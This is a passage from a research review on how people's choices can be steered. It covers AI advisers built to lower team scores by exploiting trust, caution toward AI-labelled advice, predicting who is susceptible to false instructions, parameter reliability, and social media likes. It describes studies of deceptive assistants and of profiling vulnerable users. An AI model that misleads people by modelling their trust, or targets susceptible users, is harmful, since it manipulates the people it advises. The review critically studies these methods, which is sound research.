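Here w_s and w_f are the weights that people give to successes and failures. Under this formula, a mistake lowers trust less when the adviser has a long good record. If both weights are 1, an adviser with seven successes and three failures has an expected trust of 67%, and one more failure lowers it only to 62%. The other 13 teams had an assistant with a small neural network trained to predict how teams divide their points.

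The assistant with the neural network lowered scores significantly compared with the honest rounds (p < 0.01). Scores also fell with the cognitive model, but not significantly (p = 0.12), so Musaffar and colleagues go too far in calling both assistants effective. But with only 12 teams, the result does not show that the cognitive model was harmless. The direct comparison between the two assistants is more informative, and in it the neural network lowered scores more than the cognitive model did (p < 0.05).

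This is some evidence that data-driven models work better than theory-based ones, but the two assistants also had different objectives and planned over different numbers of rounds, in addition to using different models of trust. The cognitive model was also a weak example of a theory-based model, because it predicted how teams divided their points less accurately than assuming that everyone got an equal share. In the choice game of the previous section, a schedule designed by hand around people's search for patterns did about as well as a neural network. This suggests that a theory can compete with a data-driven model at steering people, but only if it captures the right regularity in their behavior.

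The experiment also does not show that modelling trust was necessary to lower scores, because Musaffar and colleagues did not test an assistant that gave wrong answers at random, which might also have lowered them. They compared later rounds with earlier ones, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, although teams chose a similar mix of easy and hard questions in both periods.

Teams responded to the mistakes of the assistant with the neural network by placing fewer and fewer points on its answers, but it had already lowered their scores. They did not learn to give more points to their best member or fewer to their worst. Unlike many users, the students learned the correct answer after every round. Musaffar and colleagues consider their method largely ineffective in real-world settings, partly because it needs accurate records of who was right. With less feedback, a team would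 be harder to model but would also find it harder to notice a bad adviser.

### Caution toward advice labelled as AI

People may protect themselves by taking longer over an AI's advice. van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, studied this with an evidence-accumulation model, which predicts both what people choose and how long they take. In the version they used, evidence for agreeing with the advice and evidence for disagreeing build up separately, and whichever reaches its threshold first determines the choice. The average time each needs is

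time = distance to the threshold / rate of accumulation

plus a short time to see the image and press a key. Distrust could appear in this model as slower accumulation, as a starting point further from agreement or as higher thresholds for both choices.

In two experiments, each with 46 members of the public, participants looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice was labeled as coming from either an AI or humans, described as other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right in about 65% of trials in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

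People took longer over advice labelled AI than advice labelled human, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second. In the model, this delay came mainly from higher thresholds for AI-labelled advice, while evidence accumulated at about the same rate for both labels. For correct advice in the first experiment, the distance to agreement was 3.51 with the human label and 3.90 with the AI label. At a rate of 4.01, covering these distances takes 0.88 and 0.97 seconds, a difference close to the 90 milliseconds observed.

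A higher threshold can limit steering because it gives a person's own evidence more time to affect the decision. When the advice in the first experiment was wrong, the fitted values imply that disagreement reached its threshold before agreement did, by 0.58 seconds when the advice was labeled as human and 0.72 seconds when it was labeled as AI. The longer lead makes a random fluctuation less likely to cause someone to accept bad advice.

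The label had little effect on decisions. In the first experiment, it made no detectable difference to how often people agreed. In the second, it lowered agreement from 92% to 88%, but only for correct advice about unbroken bones, so the extra caution led people to reject some good advice. People also preferred to agree whatever the label, and this preference affected the thresholds 5 to 30 times as much as caution toward AI did. Anyone trying to steer people would benefit from that preference if their advice arrived before people had formed a view.

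This kind of caution also depends on having evidence independent of the assistant. Someone looking at an X-ray can keep examining the image, but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may have only the assistant's explanation. Taking more time would then expose them to more material that a steerer controls. Time pressure could remove the protection altogether, since people usually lower their thresholds when they hurry.

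This caution is not universal. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The two results are compatible because van Maanen and colleagues changed only the label on the advice, whereas Jones and colleagues compared different advisers, and the AI may have argued better. A slightly higher threshold offers little protection against an adviser with much stronger arguments.

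## Whether a person's susceptibility can be measured and predicted

People can keep following bad advice after their own experience has contradicted it. In experiments on instructed learning, researchers tell participants something false about one option and then let them learn from payoffs. Participants also learn about other options without being misled, so researchers can compare each person's learning with and without the false instruction. Most steering experiments lack this individual baseline and can measure susceptibility only as a group average. Several teams have therefore used instructed learning to look for traits that predict who keeps following a false instruction.

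### Learning under a false instruction

A typical task uses pairs of unfamiliar symbols. On each trial, the participant picks one symbol from a pair and sees whether the choice was correct, which serves as the payoff. One symbol in each pair is correct more often, which people can learn by trial and error. Before they start, the experimenter recommends the worse symbol in one pair. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, found that false instructions of this kind drove people's choices despite contrary experience.

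The effect can be large. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, ran the task with 126 people and analysed the 103 who had learned the other pairs well enough. Over 80 trials with the misdescribed pair, a typical participant picked the better symbol 43% of the time, compared with 66% for a pair with the same payoffs and no recommendation. The instruction therefore lowered the rate by about 23 percentage points. Participants improved throughout the training, but the advice kept influencing their choices. When they later chose between the recommended symbol and an equally poor one, without feedback, they picked the recommended one about 83% of the time.

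Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, the instruction distorts learning itself. When the person picks the recommended symbol, a payoff counts for more than usual and a miss counts for less:

after a payoff: Q ← Q + α₊ × g × (1 − Q)

after a miss: Q ← Q − (α₋ / m) × Q

Here g and m are at least 1, and a person with g = m = 1 ignores the instruction. Suppose the recommended symbol is correct 30% of the time and its partner 80%, and the person's ordinary learning rates for payoffs and misses are equal. Someone who ignores the instruction learns to expect 0.30 from the recommended symbol on average. With g = m = 2, the expectation rises to 0.63, and with g = m = 3 it reaches 0.79, almost the true value of the better symbol. This is the same confirmation bias as in the payoff simulations, but here the experimenter's instruction triggers it.

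In the second explanation, people learn the payoffs accurately but the instruction still affects their choices. Tardiff and colleagues modelled this by adding a fixed bonus ρ to the recommended symbol in the softmax rule:

P(recommended) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_recommended + ρ − Q_other)))

If a person expects a payoff of 0.3 from the recommended symbol and 0.8 from the other, and β = 5, they pick the recommended symbol 8% of the time without the bonus. A bonus of 0.3 raises this to 27%, and a bonus of 0.5 cancels the difference in expected payoffs and raises it to 50%. Doll and colleagues tested an earlier version of this idea, in which the bonus shrinks as the person becomes more certain of the symbol's true value.

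The two explanations imply different ways to undo the effect of bad advice. If the instruction adds a bonus, the person has still learned the payoffs accurately, and a convincing retraction should be enough to let them use what they learned. If it distorts learning, the person has learned the wrong payoffs and needs new experience as well as a retraction. None of these experiments included a retraction, so they did not test this difference.

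The evidence on which explanation is right is mixed. Doll and colleagues found that distorted learning fitted best. In Tardiff and colleagues' data, the fixed bonus did better. Its lead was clear in the final test, where they estimated that it best described 82% of participants. During training, the estimates were 40% for the fixed bonus and 36% for the shrinking bonus. The size of a person's fitted bonus correlated at −0.66 with their accuracy on the misdescribed pair. The researchers had estimated the bonus partly from those same choices, so it mostly describes what each person had already done rather than predicting their susceptibility.

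### Genes, brain stimulation and diagnosis

A predictor of susceptibility must be measured separately from the behaviour it predicts. One candidate is variation in the genes that affect dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn from prediction errors. Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011), in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, found that a variant of the gene COMT predicted how long people stuck to a false instruction as the evidence against it grew. COMT affects dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, which represents rules and instructions. Variants of two other genes, which affect dopamine in a brain region that learns values from payoffs, predicted how much people inflated outcomes that agreed with the instruction and neglected those that did not.

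Tardiff and colleagues only partly replicated the COMT result. People inherit two copies of the gene, each either Val or Met. Doll, Hutchison and Frank had compared people with at least one Met copy to people with none. When Tardiff and colleagues made the same comparison for choices during training, they found no effect (p = 0.69). However, the 15 people with two Met copies did worse on the misdescribed pair than everyone else. Variants of a second gene, DAT1, also seemed to matter. Seven people had both two Met copies and the less common form of DAT1, and all seven chose the recommended symbol every time when the final test paired it with an equally good one. A result this extreme would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison, but the researchers singled out this group after analyzing the data in several ways, and seven people are too few to support a prediction.

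In the same experiment, Tardiff and colleagues also tried to change susceptibility directly. They gave participants either a weak electric current over the left prefrontal cortex or a sham treatment. One direction of current should have strengthened the instruction's influence. People who received it were slower to abandon the advice between the first and second quarters of training (p = 0.03), but the current had no significant effect over training as a whole (p = 0.97). The opposite current had no significant effect at any point. Tardiff and colleagues also could not confirm an effect of the current on the fitted bonus.

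Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) studied a situation closer to AI advice in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. They had 100 people perform a simulated military command task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong, and linked variants of another gene to how often people followed the aid's bad advice. Nobody could responsibly use these genetic results to pick out susceptible people, because studies of single genes in samples this small have often failed to hold up in larger ones, and the links may not apply to every kind of belief. According to a 2020 dissertation, *Dopaminergic Genes Predictive of Unmotivated Confirmation Bias are not Predictive of Motivated Confirmation Bias*, the genes from the 2011 study do not predict bias when a belief is part of someone's identity, as political beliefs often are.

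Diagnosis is another possible predictor, but in one study a false instruction swayed patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and healthy people about equally. Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, gave the symbol task to 102 patients and 120 healthy people. The recommended symbol was correct 30% of the time and its partner 80%. In the first ten trials with this pair, patients picked the better symbol 43% of the time and healthy people 48%. Those rates were lower than for an equally easy pair without a recommendation, by 15 percentage points for patients and 21 for healthy people, and the difference between the two drops was not significant. The result doesn't support the idea that people with psychotic disorders are easier to mislead in general, which reports of delusions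 growing during long chatbot conversations might suggest.

Frydecka and colleagues also conclude that patients were slower to overcome the instruction, but their evidence for this is thin. Between the first ten and last ten trials, patients improved by 10 points on the misdescribed pair and healthy people by 13, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.43). Patients did worse on this pair on average, but also on most of the others. In one further comparison, which was just significant (p = 0.045), healthy people improved much more on the misdescribed pair than on the ordinary one, while patients improved about equally on both. This happened mainly because healthy people did well on the ordinary pair from the start and gained less than one point there.

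An earlier study, with 48 patients and 38 healthy people, found that patients were less biased by the instruction. Frydecka and colleagues point out that this sample was small. Most of their own patients were in hospital, and the groups in such studies vary in symptoms and medication, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. So far, researchers can't use a diagnosis of schizophrenia to predict whether someone will be more or less susceptible to a false instruction about payoffs. The diagnosis may still matter for conversations about a person's own fears, which have little in common with choosing between symbols.

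### Predicting who will yield to an adversary

A false instruction is a crude way to steer someone because it does not adapt to the person. In the 2026 workshop paper *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues tried to predict who would yield to an adversary that controls the task. They fitted four-unit recurrent networks, similar to those of Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, to people's choices in a two-armed bandit task and a go/no-go task.

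Networks this small are easy to inspect. For each kind of event, such as choosing the first option and getting no reward, George and colleagues calculated a fixed point, the preference at which the network would settle if that event kept happening. They expressed it in log odds, where 0 means indifference between the options. For unrewarded choices of one option, the fixed point was −0.24 without an adversary and 1.11 with one (p < 0.001), or 44% and 75% as probabilities. The fixed point for rewarded choices did not change significantly (p = 0.40).

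The adversary therefore seems to have changed how people respond to getting nothing. This would fit its tactics in the payoff experiments, where it first won a player over and then paid out less often. George and colleagues conclude in one version of the paper that an adversary reshapes all of a person's preferences, and in another that it targets specific parts of them. The result for paid choices supports the narrower conclusion. Part of the change may also come from the payoffs rather than the people, since a simple network fitted to an unusual schedule can end up describing the schedule.

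George and colleagues' boldest claim is that an individual's risk can be predicted before any steering begins. They base this on the finding that a person's baseline, as the network represented it, correlated with their susceptibility at r = −0.60, with a slope of −0.86. They propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's records, flag users whose fixed points drift outside the normal range and identify vulnerable people in advance.

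A slope close to −1 can arise even if the baseline predicts nothing useful. Suppose that susceptibility is the change from baseline, so

change = end state − baseline

Because the baseline appears on both sides of the comparison, with a minus sign in the change, the slopes are linked:

slope of change on baseline = slope of end state on baseline − 1

If an adversary brings everyone to an average end state of 1.1, wherever they began, people who start at −2 move by 3.1 on average and people who start at 1 move by 0.1. The baseline then contains no information about where anyone ends up, but it still appears to be an excellent guide to susceptibility, because average movement plotted against baseline has a slope of exactly −1.

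If George and colleagues used a change of this kind, their slope of −0.86 means that people who differed by 1 at baseline differed by only 0.14 on average at the end. Together with r = −0.60, the slope implies a correlation of about 0.12 between baseline and end state, so the baseline would explain between 1% and 2% of the variation in end state. If the baseline had no relation to the end state, the same spread of scores would have produced r = −0.65, slightly stronger than the correlation they report.

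George and colleagues do not define susceptibility in either of their abstracts, so it is unclear whether the objection applies. The negative slope and its unit, logits per logit, would both fit a measure of susceptibility as a change from baseline. It is also unclear how they obtained each person's baseline. Their tasks match those of the earlier experiments with a trained adversary, in which different people played with and without steering. If they used those data, they had no record of how steered players behaved without steering and must have estimated it, for example from early trials or a simulation.

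A comparison group that plays two ordinary sessions would help settle the question. If this group shows the same slope between baseline and change, steering does not explain the slope. Researchers could also report how well the baseline predicts the end state instead of the change, since the change is itself calculated from the baseline.

A more promising finding may be that the 36% of people they classed as resistant were close to indifferent between the options at baseline. These people may be real examples of the learners with low choice sensitivity who were hard to steer in the payoff simulations, but they may also have paid little attention to the task.

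### How stable fitted parameters are

Noise adds to the problem with change scores. A person whose baseline score is too low by chance will tend to score higher next time, with or without an adversary. The size of this effect depends on test–retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. If reliability is 0.4 and steering moves everyone by the same amount, regressing change on baseline still gives a slope of −0.6.

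Test–retest reliabilities as low as 0.4 are common for the parameters of learning models. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) had online workers repeat one of two tasks after five weeks. In a two-armed bandit with 69 people, the reliability of the learning rates was between 0.02 and 0.27, depending on the model and how the researchers fitted it. In the other task, which had 47 people, the better and worse options switched from time to time. The reliability in this task was at most 0.56 for the learning rate for losses and at most 0.12 for the learning rate for gains.

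The participants were more consistent on other measures. Their scores on personality questionnaires had reliabilities of 0.68 to 0.93. Even how hungry they felt, which Schaaf and colleagues asked about along with mood, was more stable over five weeks (0.37) than any learning rate in the bandit task. Simple counts of behaviour were also more reliable than the learning rates. In the same task, how often someone repeated a choice after a good outcome had a reliability of 0.53.

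Too little data can explain only part of the low reliability of people's estimated learning rates. Schaaf and colleagues simulated people whose parameters never changed and gave them the same bandit task twice. The better methods for fitting the model recovered learning rates with reliabilities of 0.55 to 0.86. The reliabilities for real people were far lower, so how they learned may have changed between sessions, or the model may have described it badly.

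Other studies have had much better results. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart, on a bandit task with four options whose chances of winning and losing drifted over time. The model worked for 47 of them, and its learning rates had reliabilities of 0.60 for rewards and 0.63 for punishments. A joint analysis of both sessions raised these to 0.71 and 0.85. The higher figures estimate how stable the underlying learning rates are once the model allows for noise, but an estimate from a single session still contains that noise.

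Mkrtchian and colleagues then used each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices in the second. The predictions were better than chance and better than those based on other people's parameters. This is direct evidence that a model fitted to a person's choices can help predict what that person chooses later, at least when the task stays the same and nobody is trying to influence them.

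Reliability also depends on the design of the task. The Pavlovian go/no-go task is a standard laboratory measure of a common bias toward acting when there is something to win and holding back when there is something to lose. Three studies had found that its reliability was poor, including 0.10 for this bias over 6 to 18 months. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, then turned the task into a game about repairing robots. Players had to learn whether to press a key or do nothing for each type of robot.

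In the first experiment by Zorowitz and colleagues, 103 people played up to four times within a month. Most of them became so good at the game that little difference between them remained, and the reliability of one parameter fell to 0.38. The researchers then replaced the 8 types of robot with 24 and showed each one fewer times, so that practice helped less. With 110 new people, reliabilities ranged from 0.70 to 0.99.

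| Study | Task | People | Time between sessions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaaf and colleagues | Two-armed bandit | 69 | Five weeks | 0.02 to 0.27 (learning rates) |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Reversal task | 47 | Five weeks | −0.15 to 0.12 (gains), 0.15 to 0.56 (losses) |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Four-armed bandit | 47 | Two weeks | 0.60 and 0.63 (learning rates) |
| Zorowitz and colleagues | Go/no-go, first version | 103 | Days to weeks | As low as 0.38 (all parameters) |
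| Zorowitz and colleagues | Go/no-go, redesigned | 110 | Days to weeks | 0.70 to 0.99 (all parameters) |

Schaaf and colleagues cite another good result, of 0.74 to 0.82, from a task in which people stated their predictions. This let researchers calculate learning rates directly instead of inferring them from choices. A chatbot that asks users how sure they are could collect similar data.

Even a very reliable measurement may not carry over to another situation. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. Some of this variation makes sense, because the highest rate came from a task in which the better option switched without warning, so fast learning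 helped. But people who learned faster than others in one task did not reliably do so in another. Studies of how learning rates change with age also contradict one another, and Eckstein and colleagues suggest that differences between tasks are one reason. A learning rate from a laboratory game is therefore a doubtful guide to how people learn from a social media feed.

Decision noise, the opposite of choice sensitivity, carried over better. A person's noise in one task helped to predict their noise in another, though less well than if it were a fixed trait. In the study by Schaaf and colleagues, choice sensitivity was also more stable over time than the learning rates, with reliabilities of 0.38 to 0.70 under the better fitting methods. If any parameter of these models can identify people who are hard to steer through payoffs, choice sensitivity is the best candidate.

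### What noise does to a prediction

Low reliability limits how well any parameter can predict susceptibility. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the parameter × reliability of susceptibility)

Suppose people's true learning rates correlate with their true susceptibility at 0.6, which would be a strong relationship. If the measurements have reliabilities of 0.4 for the learning rate and 0.6 for susceptibility, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.29. The measured learning rate then explains about 9% of the variance in measured susceptibility, instead of the 36% it would explain if both were measured without error.

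A correlation of 0.29 is not much help in making decisions about individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person with an above-average learning rate has about a 60% chance of showing above-average susceptibility, compared with 50% by chance. Without any noise, the figure would be 70%. A weak correlation is also harder to detect. A study needs about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29, but only about 20 for one of 0.6, so the genetic subgroups of 15 and 7 people look even less informative.

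The assumed reliability of 0.6 for susceptibility may be too generous. Susceptibility is a difference between two scores, and both contain noise. If each has a reliability of 0.6 and the two correlate at 0.4, the reliability of the difference is

(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.33

and the observed correlation falls from 0.29 to 0.22. The real figure is unknown, because none of these studies steered the same people on two occasions and checked whether the same ones gave way.

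Long records on each user reduce the noise in a company's estimates. If noise were the only problem, four times as much data would raise reliability from 0.4 to 0.73. But the simulations by Schaaf and colleagues suggest that real people also change between sessions, and old records do not help with that. Recent behaviour in the same setting is likely to be more useful than a large archive from a different setting.

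Low reliability also does not protect people in general from influence. A schedule that works on the average person can be used without ranking individuals, as the fixed schedules in the choice game were. A closed-loop system does not need stable traits either, because it can respond to what a person is doing now. Poor reliability mainly hinders anyone trying to identify susceptible people in advance, whether to target them or, as a researcher or regulator might, to protect them.

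### General predictors of behaviour

Another approach is to predict choices directly, without describing each person by a few parameters. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced the best-known attempt, Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. It predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far.

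Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or number of options. Centaur does not estimate a separate learning rate for each person, but it can use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions to their habits. This avoids the problem of carrying a parameter from one task to another, although Centaur still needs a record of some of a person's behaviour before its predictions for them can differ from those for anyone else.

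Steering a person's choices takes more than predicting the next one accurately. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur could stand in for a participant by making a whole series of choices on its own. They found that it behaved systematically differently from people, even though its predictions were accurate. Small errors can build up when Centaur plays alone because each of its choices becomes part of the record it uses to make the next one, whereas when it predicts a real person's next choice, the record contains what that person actually did.

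Training an adversary requires a simulated person that can make choices on its own. An adversary trained against Centaur could learn to exploit patterns in Centaur's choices that are not found in people's, as the adversary in the choice game may have done with the learner model it trained against. Neither Binz and colleagues nor Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on people whom someone was trying to steer, so its accuracy in ordinary experiments does not show that it could predict who would be swayed.

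## What social media records show about learning from likes

Laboratory games last minutes and pay cents, while social media platforms hold years of records of the same people receiving likes, a reward many of them care about. Likes usually come from other users, but the platform's ranking algorithm influences how many people see each post, and so how many likes it gets. If people learn from likes as they learn from points in laboratory games, whoever controls the ranking partly controls the rewards they learn from.

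### A model of when people post

Someone posting on Instagram mainly has to decide when to post next. To describe this, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, adapted a model of how quickly laboratory animals press a lever for food. The user keeps a running estimate R̄ of the average payoff per unit of time. After each post, the prediction error is

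prediction error = likes − C/τ − R̄ × τ

where τ is the gap between posts and C is how much effort posting costs this user. The term C/τ penalises posting in quick succession, and R̄ × τ stands for the likes the user misses by waiting. The user then revises both R̄ and the typical gap by an amount that depends on the learning rate α.

If every post earns L likes, the average payoff per unit of time is L/τ − C/τ², which is highest when

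τ = 2C / L

A user whose posts start to earn twice as many likes should therefore wait half as long between them.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to 851,946 posts by 2,039 Instagram users who had entered a photography contest, and to 190,721 picture posts by 2,127 members of forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They compared it with a model in which each person posts at a constant average rate. The learning model fit better for about 70% of the Instagram users, and it also fit better on all three forums. Instagram users waited about 18%, or eight hours, less between posts when their estimated average reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter.

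A model that assumes people post at a constant rate is easy to outperform, because people post more in some months than in others for reasons unrelated to likes. But likes also helped predict the next gap between posts in a separate test that accounted for earlier gaps.

The experiment by Lindström and colleagues gives better evidence that likes cause people to post sooner. For 25 minutes, 176 online workers could post humorous pictures whenever they wanted. Each post earned 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varying between people. The gaps between posts were 10.9% longer in the half with fewer likes (p = 0.013). This effect is small given that the average number of likes differed more than threefold between the halves. In the model, the best response to the higher number of likes would be to post about three times as often.

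### Learning and habit

Habit may explain part of this weak response. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, combined the two influences in one equation:

expected gap = ω × usual gap + (1 − ω) × C / expected likes

The habit weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the usual gap is a running average of the user's recent gaps. Suppose someone posts every two days and then comes to expect twice as many likes. With no habit (ω = 0), the expected gap drops to one day. With ω = 0.8, it first drops only to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 days. But each shorter gap lowers the usual gap, so the expected gap gradually approaches one day as well. In this model, habit delays the effect of likes without preventing it. The delay matters more in a 25-minute experiment than on a platform, where the effect has longer to build up.

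Turner and colleagues compared seven models on 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. Models that combined learning and habit did best, and they also beat the model by Lindström and colleagues. The study found little sign of a positivity bias, since separate learning rates for good and bad surprises improved the fit in an exploratory sample but not in the larger confirmatory sample.

Users posted sooner after a post that earned more likes than their recent average, a pattern that simulated users without reward learning did not show. The effect was again small. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between a post's likes and the recent average predicted a change of only 0.03 standard deviations in the time until the next post. People who posted more often had stronger habits, so the most frequent posters may be among the slowest to react when their likes change.

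Scrolling may differ from posting. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) had people choose whether to work for time on TikTok, and fitted a model of how they weighed effort against viewing time. In the first experiment, 95 people were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix. In the second, with 235 people, removing the colour and sound made TikTok much less enjoyable but did not reduce people's general willingness to work for it. People who considered themselves addicted were no more willing than others, though the evidence for this was weak. Making a feed more or less pleasant may therefore have little immediate effect on how much people want to use it.

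### Followers, views and missing users

Likes and posting can rise together even if neither causes the other. A person who becomes more involved in a network gains followers, who bring more likes, and may post more because of the new friendships. Comparing each user's behaviour with their own average removes the effect of stable differences in network size, but not the effect of this growth. A holiday or a major news event can also raise both likes and posting within days.

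Researchers who have only posts and like counts also do not know how many people saw each post, so ten likes from 20 viewers look the same to them as ten likes from 10,000. Posting often may change how widely the algorithm shows someone's posts, but Turner and colleagues assume that likes do not depend on the time between posts. A platform can count views and vary its ranking at random, so it could measure the effect of likes far better than outside researchers can.

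The studies also leave out people who rarely post. Lindström and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than ten posts, and Turner and colleagues required at least 80 within a year. Someone who got few likes at first and soon stopped posting would be missing from both studies. These may be the people who learn fastest from disappointment, so the studies probably understate how strongly a lack of likes discourages people.

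### Differences between users

Lindström and colleagues sorted users into four groups by their fitted parameters, the largest with 41% of users and the smallest with 7%. One group had low learning rates and barely responded to likes. Two others posted readily in response to likes but for different reasons, one of them mainly because posting took little effort. Lindström and colleagues suggest that platforms could help users in that group by making posting take more effort. A company that wanted more posts could use the same profiles to decide which users to send extra likes and which to offer an easier way to post.

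Depression may also affect how people respond to likes. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) used records from 7,736 Twitter users to measure how the average number of likes on one day predicted the number of posts on the next. The link was more positive in people with depression in all three datasets, although depression was measured differently in each. Laboratory studies typically find the opposite, that people with depression respond less to rewards.

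The differences were small, with standardised effects of 0.008 to 0.026. In the third dataset, more likes predicted slightly fewer posts the next day for the average user (−0.017), and depression only weakened this negative link. By these estimates, the link would reach zero at a depression score about two standard deviations above average and become positive only above that. The results therefore do not show that likes generally make people with depression post more. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between their model's parameters and well-being, but they used a happiness questionnaire, which may miss what a depression scale measures.

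### Adolescents

In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the model by Lindström and colleagues to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents, estimated to be 13 to 19 years old, and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher than the adults', while the effort cost of posting was about the same in both groups.

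Learning rates varied so much within each group that the 44% difference between adolescents and adults was a standardised difference of only 0.08. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. Age is therefore almost useless for predicting how strongly a particular user responds to likes.

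The model cannot reliably identify which individuals are responsive to likes. When da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated users with known learning rates and fitted the model to their posts, the estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.18. Averages for large groups were accurate enough to compare. In a further study of 96 people aged 18 to 24, they linked individual learning rates to the size of the amygdala and other brain regions. They called this analysis exploratory, and such noisy estimates are a weak basis for it.

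Adolescents also posted on Instagram less often than adults and received more likes per post, 207 on average compared with 97. The model uses raw like counts, so this difference makes its learning rates hard to compare between the two groups. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out that adolescents' followers may also better represent their wider social circle, which would make each like more meaningful.

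An experiment removed some of these differences by giving both groups similar numbers of likes from strangers. For 14 minutes, 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40 posted humorous pictures. Posts received 28 to 34 likes in the first half and 6 to 18 in the second. On a 100-point scale, mood fell by 6.0 points in the younger group and 2.7 in the older (p = 0.036). Everyone received more likes in the first half, so boredom may have contributed to the fall. The drop in likes did not affect posting speed differently in the two groups. It seems to have upset younger people more, without making their behaviour easier to change.

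Laboratory work suggests that adolescents also differ from adults in how they learn from losses and from options they did not choose. In *The Computational Development of Reinforcement Learning during Adolescence* (Palminteri, Kilford and colleagues, 2016), 18 adolescents and 20 adults learned which of two symbols was more likely to win a point or avoid losing one. Adolescents learned to win points as well as adults did, but were worse at learning to avoid losses. Seeing the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen raised adults' accuracy at winning points from 65% to 78%, while adolescents stayed at about 68%. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant during learning, but it was in a later test of what they remembered. A simple Q-learning model described the adolescents best, whereas adults also learned from the symbol they had not chosen and judged each outcome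 against what was typical for that pair of symbols.

If this holds in larger samples, telling adolescents what they are missing elsewhere may protect them less than it protects adults. It would also mean that adolescents do not learn faster from every kind of payoff. Their higher learning rate on Instagram may reflect how much they care about likes or how they use the platform.

These findings don't establish that adolescents are easier to steer. A higher learning rate means greater sensitivity to likes, but in the payoff simulations the fast learners who were won over quickly also left quickly. da Silva Pinho and colleagues likewise expect adolescents to disengage sooner when likes stop coming. No study described here used an algorithm to steer both age groups toward a target, such as a type of post, and compared how far they moved.

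### Moral outrage

Likes can influence what people say as well as how often they post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a classifier, which agreed with human labels 75% of the time, to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. If a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, their statistical model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage from that user the next day. The estimate adjusts for the user's follower count, overall tweeting and feedback on other tweets.

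The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, who may have already learned what their followers like. It was also weaker in politically extreme networks. People there expressed more outrage regardless of their own politics, perhaps because they could see from others' posts what was normal, or because angrier people choose more extreme networks.

Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether likes change what people post. Participants read 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one on the same topic. In one experiment, outrage earned more likes for everyone, and people chose it increasingly often, even if they had started out in a calm network. In the other, neutral tweets earned more likes in the calm network, and people there learned to choose those, which suggests that the same kind of learning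 can encourage restraint as well as outrage.

These experiments come close to steering, because the researchers chose which kind of tweet to reward and people shifted toward it. But the rewards followed a plan that did not adapt to each person, and participants in the first experiment knew that their bonus depended on likes. People may be less willing to change their tone when the opinions are their own and friends will read them.

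Brady and colleagues argue that a ranking algorithm designed to increase engagement can promote outrage on a real platform even if nobody intends it to. Outraged posts attract more reactions, so the algorithm shows them to more people, and their writers learn from the extra likes to express more outrage.

The algorithm can also influence users through the posts it shows them. In the experiment that rewarded outrage in both networks, people who had read mostly outraged tweets favoured outrage by about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes. Those who had read only neutral tweets favoured neutral ones by 1.7 to one. The instructions told participants to learn what their network preferred, which probably made this effect stronger than it would be in ordinary scrolling.

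## What trials of persuasive chatbots show about people and conditions

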